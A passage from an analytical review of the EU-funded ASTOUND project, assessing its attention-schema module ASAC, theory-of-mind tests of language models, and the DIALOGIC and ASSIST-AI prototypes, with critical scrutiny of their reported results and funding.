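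Even these gains are uncertain. According to the paper, the comparison model started with its last layer reset to random values, while the model with ASAC kept its pretrained weights in every layer. This difference could account for some or all of the advantage. The models are also known to be almost equal in size only in the image experiments. Some of the reported p-values are hard to believe. For film reviews, the paper gives a p-value of 0.0001 for a gain of 0.7 points over five runs, although the comparison model's accuracy varied by about a full point between runs.

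In the experiments, DistilBERT classified single sentences or pairs of sentences, or rated how similar the sentences in a pair were, and none involved dialogue. Unlike the studies by Liu and colleagues and Farrell and colleagues, the experiments also did not include another agent whose attention the network had to model. They therefore did not test the conversational benefits that ASTOUND promised.

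### The module and the theory

Saxena and colleagues argue that a controller based on AST should abstract, manipulate and predict attention. In their view, the codebook abstracts attention by reducing many patterns to a few, quantisation manipulates it by steering the network towards particular elements, and the decoder predicts it by rebuilding the scores from the chosen entry.

The claim about abstraction is the most convincing. A codebook entry is a simplified description of a state of attention, and the network learns it without anyone specifying its content. In this respect ASAC improves on Wilterson and Graziano's agent, which was given a ready-made schema.

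Manipulation is harder to judge. The module does change the scores, and the task error trains it to change them in useful ways, but the reconstruction error trains it to copy them. Because the module adds its output to the original scores, a perfect copy would double them. In the example above, doubling alone would raise the first patch's share from 63% to 84%, most of the way to the 88% that the module produced. Doubling sharpens attention everywhere but doesn't redirect it, and a network trained from scratch could cancel the effect by learning smaller scores. The module can therefore redirect attention only where its copy is inaccurate and pulls attention towards a more typical pattern.

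Forcing any signal through a small set of options, as ASAC's codebook does, removes fine variation. That might be useful and would explain the resistance to noise, whether or not the codebook counts as a model of attention. The researchers compared ASAC only with a network that has no module. They could have tested whether the benefit depends on modelling attention by putting the same module elsewhere in the network, removing the codebook, or setting λ to zero so that training didn't reward an accurate model. Liu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they moved their mask from the attention scores to other parts of the agent.

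ASAC's decoder estimates scores that the encoder received a moment earlier, so it describes present attention but does not predict where attention will go next, as both AST and ASTOUND's definition of artificial consciousness require. It is comparable to a body schema that roughly represents the arm's current position but not its future one. ASAC also retains no information from one input to the next, unlike the recurrent network in the Montreal study. The researchers could have trained the decoder to output the scores of the following layer or, in a chatbot, those for the next word. The reconstruction error would then have measured prediction in the sense that the theory requires.

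ASAC represents the current state of attention and has some influence over it, but it does not meet the indicator property AST-1, which requires a predictive model. Chandaria and colleagues offer a looser standard. They suggest that, if AST is right, an AI system might develop consciousness with an attention mechanism, which transformers arguably have already, and a descriptive model of that mechanism. ASAC has both, at least in a simple form.

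But they also imagine asking such a system what it is. It would consult its model and might report having a mind that is focusing on the user's words. ASAC cannot do this, because the chosen entry goes only to the decoder and the networks output only categories or ratings. It implements the schema's role in controlling attention but not its role in claims of awareness.

A chatbot could in principle supply the missing language, but Saxena and colleagues left the use of their controller in large language models to future work. By then, more than a year and a half had passed since the date the EIC gives for an architecture designed for that purpose, and ASTOUND had already released its two dialogue agents.

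## The dialogue agents that ASTOUND delivered, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before ASTOUND began. The consortium had set out to make chatbots more adaptable and coherent, and ChatGPT, which anyone could use, was much better in both respects than the chatbots the partners had known when they wrote their proposal. The project's first-year report on CORDIS calls this a new paradigm. The partners now wanted to build on large language models and work on new problems, including common sense, ethical alignment and handling images and sound.

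According to the EIC page on ASTOUND's results, EIC support helped the partners "pivot fast when LLMs reshaped the field". Its timeline dates the new focus to May 2024, four months after the design of the schema architecture. From then on, the project developed "contextually aware" tools for communication between people and AI. Two prototypes followed, a document explainer called DIALOGIC and a museum guide called ASSIST-AI.

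### Theory of mind without a schema

The consortium's own research had meanwhile weakened the case for the original plan. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, a group that included Manzi and Graziano, compared language models with 1,907 people on tests of theory of mind. Their paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. A summary on the project's blog, *Testing theory of mind in Large Language models and humans* (fjmirandav, 2024), lists four of the abilities they tested in GPT-4 and LLaMA2:

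- understanding false beliefs, such as where John will look for his keys if someone moved them while he was out
- interpreting indirect requests, such as "it's cold in here" from someone who wants the window closed
- recognising irony
- recognising a faux pas, such as a guest mocking a painting without knowing that the host painted it

The models could imitate human reasoning on several of the tests, but also had their own biases. The GPT models were "hyperconservative": when the evidence was insufficient, they hesitated to draw a conclusion, while people tended to make a definite judgement. Both families of models are now several generations old, so the results show what language models could do early in the project.

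Nobody had given these models an attention schema, yet they already showed much of the social skill that ASTOUND expected a schema to add, so a chatbot with a schema would now have to outperform them. A supporter of AST could reply that a network trained on so much human writing may have formed its own schema. The study cannot settle this, because it compared answers and did not examine the networks. Good scores on short tests also don't guarantee that a model will adapt to someone over a long conversation, which was one of the gains ASTOUND had promised.

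### DIALOGIC

Indeep AI released DIALOGIC in December 2024 to help people write and understand complicated documents, and later chose insurance as its first market. CORDIS describes the platform in its summary of a later grant, which covers both what ASTOUND had built and what Indeep AI planned to develop further:

- An analysis engine flags violations of the maxims of Paul Grice, a philosopher who held that cooperative speakers are truthful, informative, relevant and clear.
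- A theory-of-mind module adapts explanations to different kinds of reader.
- A web-based editor lets people draft documents together.
- A file format, the Dynamic Portable Document Format (DPDF), stores a document's semantic structure along with information about how people interact with it.
- JedAI, a browser plugin, personalises the content for each reader.
- The TRIC label rates a document's truthfulness, relevance, informativeness and clarity.

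If an insurance policy promises on page 2 to cover water damage but excludes floods on page 30, the engine might flag the promise as incomplete. JedAI might then explain the exclusion in simple terms to a first-time buyer and more briefly to a broker.

None of these components is described as modelling attention. The theory-of-mind module comes closest to AST's account of how people understand each other, but a program can adapt an explanation to a reader's age or expertise without representing what the reader is attending to. The interaction data in a DPDF file might support a model of the reader's attention, though CORDIS does not mention this use.

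The grant summary reports that pilots with the insurer AXA and ACB brokers raised comprehension by 30%, reduced complaints by 40% and cut support costs by 25%. It does not give the number of participants, how comprehension was measured, or what the results were compared with. The timeline on the company's European Innovation Council profile lists "preliminary pilot tests" for the first half of 2025 and "structured impact pilots" for 2026 and 2027. The percentages are therefore best treated as early estimates from a company seeking funding.

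The summary also cites the paper by Strachan and colleagues as peer review of the platform's results. That study tested GPT-4 and LLaMA2, not DIALOGIC. It may have given Indeep AI reason to think a language model could adapt to its readers, but it is not evidence that DIALOGIC does.

### Data for a museum chatbot

The Universidad Politécnica de Madrid had been working on museums since the project's first year, when it used GPT-3.5 to write artificial conversations about 800 artworks as training data for the planned chatbot. *Design, Generation and Evaluation of a Synthetic Dialogue Dataset* (Rachidi, Ezzakri and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the conversations were incoherent and some contained invented facts.

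The Madrid researchers built a replacement, ArtGenEval-GPT++. To reduce fabrication, they first asked a GPT model to name the artist of each work from the title alone. If the model failed, they asked again with details such as the year and movement, and they discarded the work if the model failed again. They also added some further works, bringing the total to 821.

A program then combined features at random, excluding unlikely cases such as a child who is an art expert. The features included the chatbot's role and tone, the visitor's age, knowledge, mood and ethnicity, and interruptions such as a fire alarm. A version of GPT-4 turned the combinations into about 12,500 dialogues. In one, an angry child in a hurry asks about a painting of a robbery, and the chatbot compares the figures to a toy battle.

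GPT-4 also graded the dialogues by trying to work out which features the instructions had specified. It was right about the artist's name in 94.7% of cases, the visitor's emotion in 86.2%, the visitor's level of knowledge in 80.8% and the type of interruption in only 58.3%. Some errors came from the writing stage. When the instructions called for the visitor to steal or damage an artwork, GPT-4 often had someone else do it. The paper gives an overall score of 85.5%, but the eleven accuracies it lists average about 78%.

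These figures measure how recognisably the dialogues followed their instructions, as judged by the same kind of model that wrote them. They don't show whether visitors would find such a chatbot helpful, and Rachidi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect every invented fact. *Evaluating emotional and subjective responses in synthetic art-related dialogues* describes an earlier framework from the same line of work. That framework was meant to include invented facts in the evaluation, because previous research on artificial dialogues had neglected them.

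Rachidi and colleagues say the dataset is for training agents with "artificial awareness capabilities". In practice, this means the chatbot takes account of who the visitor is, how the visitor feels and what is happening nearby. They mention AST only in their plans, as a possible basis for modelling visitors' minds.

*Context or Retrieval?* (Ramos-Varela, Bellver-Soler and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to give a museum chatbot the reliable facts it needs. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a database for relevant passages and gives them to a language model. The other method gives the model everything available about the artwork. The researchers tested both on 12,240 questions about 1,020 artworks. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and the researchers scored each result by how closely its meaning matched the reference, with 1 as a perfect match.

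A small language model that received the full text scored 0.879 on average, while the best retrieval method scored 0.698. The comparison was uneven, however, because the language model wrote an answer and the retrieval method returned a raw passage, which would lose points for extra material even if it contained the right name. The researchers suggest giving the retrieved passages to a language model next. Both methods determine only which text the model receives, not how it attends to that text.

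### ASSIST-AI

An EIC Booster Grant, which ran from February to July 2025, paid for a study of the market for museum chatbots. ASTOUND's *Awarded an EIC Booster Grant* announced that they would improve visits by "leveraging artificial awareness". Indeep AI led the work, and the Madrid team released ASSIST-AI in May. Guragain, Bellver Soler and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized, Multimodal AI Assistant for Enhancing Museum Visitor Experience*, explain how it works:

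1. The visitor fills in a form with a name, country, age group, level of art knowledge and the time available. The program turns this into standing instructions for a language model. A Spanish teenager might get casual language and contemporary references, and a retired expert several paragraphs of historical context.
2. The visitor selects an artwork or uploads a photo of one. For a photo, the program crops out the artwork, searches a database for similar images and then compares the best candidates in finer detail.
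3. The visitor can select a "point of interest", such as a figure in a painting. AI models find and describe these points in advance, and curators can correct them.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial language model from Google, writes the reply. It draws on the visitor's profile, the conversation so far and a database that links artworks to artists, movements and periods.
5. A separate model, LlamaGuard, screens the visitor's messages and the replies for harmful content. The guide can also listen and speak, in Spanish and English.

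*ASSIST* (Ramos-Varela, Guragain and colleagues, 2025) describes these parts as a team of semi-autonomous agents that exchange messages. One identifies artworks, another handles points of interest, a third writes the replies, and others deal with speech and safety. Developers can add or replace an agent without rebuilding the rest. None of the agents is assigned to model attention.

Guragain and colleagues say that AST "directly informed" the personalisation, and that the guide does not attempt "full attentional control or self-awareness". It approximates the visitor's awareness from the profile, the conversation and the artwork or detail that the visitor has selected. The record of the selected artwork has some connection with the theory, because it crudely describes where the visitor's attention is. But an audio guide with numbered buttons has the same information, and the record does not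 predict where the visitor will look next.

The guide has no published model of its own attention either. Gemini is proprietary, so the Madrid team could not have inserted a controller like ASAC between its attention layers. Ramos-Varela and colleagues describe a search that starts when a visitor gazes at a sculpture, but their system works from photos and has no eye-tracking component. Both papers leave the analysis of visitors' attention, for example from their voices, to future work.

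The evaluation was a focus group of 30 people on 12 June 2025. Twenty came from museums, heritage sites and similar institutions, and the other ten were "project experts". They watched a presentation and videos of the prototype, then gave their opinions on the spot or in a questionnaire. They praised the automatic detection of points of interest and the speech functions. Their opinions are useful for judging whether museums might want the product, but no real visitors had used the guide yet.

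The abstract of *ASSIST* claims "enhanced visitor experience and knowledge retention", although the paper describes no test of what anyone remembered. The abstract also claims 92% accuracy in identifying artworks, but the accuracy column in the paper's results table is blank. The table gives a response time of under a second for a database of 20 images. The team also fine-tuned a language model on artificial museum conversations and found that it did not consistently outperform commercial models.

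### The missing comparison

According to a testimonial on the EIC's page, the project created agents with "genuine social competence" by "operationalizing" AST. The testimonial uses "we" and names no speaker, so the partners, rather than the EIC, may have written it. The page's own summary says instead that ASTOUND turned "Theory of Mind principles" into architectures and prototypes.

The testimonial has some basis if it refers to the research on transformers, since ASAC puts part of the theory into a working module. It is much harder to defend as a description of the two agents, because their published descriptions include no attention schema and the published evaluations do not compare their social competence with an ordinary language model's.

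The Hamburg group's planned study of people talking to chatbots with and without "consciousness" could have supplied that evidence. CORDIS lists nearly fifty publications for the project, but none of their titles refers to such a study. Only one title mentions an attention schema, that of the Montreal study of agents that work in teams. The other publications cover topics such as automatic scoring of dialogue, sign language and the detection of Parkinson's disease, and include a 2026 paper on a software architecture for personalised experiences.

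As described, neither prototype could have served as the "conscious" chatbot in that study. Researchers could compare ASSIST-AI with and without its visitor profiles, but the comparison would measure the value of personalisation, not of an attention schema.

The list also includes no title on the "Turing-Graziano test", which the Hamburg group had planned to develop from its work on theory of mind. A high score on theory-of-mind tests cannot show that a chatbot has an attention schema if GPT-4 can do well on several of them without a purpose-built one. In a test based on AST, researchers would also have to ask the chatbot about its own attention and check its answers against a record of what the network was attending to.

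### Funding after ASTOUND

In September 2025, both teams applied for European Innovation Council (EIC) Transition grants, which help researchers turn results into products. Indeep AI won one for DIALOGIC in January 2026. The Madrid team's proposal, AIDA, received a Seal of Excellence, which the EIC gives to proposals it considers excellent but lacks the budget to fund. According to the EIC's *EIC selects 40 new Transition projects* (2026), 40 of 611 proposals won funding and 228 received the seal.

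Indeep AI's grant is worth €2.5 million, the maximum. The competition was open to every field, and its grants help recipients validate a technology and develop a business plan. The award is therefore a sign of confidence in DIALOGIC as a product, but it provides little evidence about whether an attention schema improves a chatbot.

The company plans to spend 2026 and 2027 taking DIALOGIC from level 4 to level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, roughly from a laboratory prototype to a demonstration in realistic conditions. It intends to seek patents on the document format, JedAI and the analysis engine in 2027, and to enter the market fully in 2028. Its profile on the European Innovation Council website now describes DIALOGIC as a "precision communication" protocol that reveals deception and hidden risks in documents. The profile mentions theory of mind and linguistics, but neither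 attention schema theory nor artificial consciousness.
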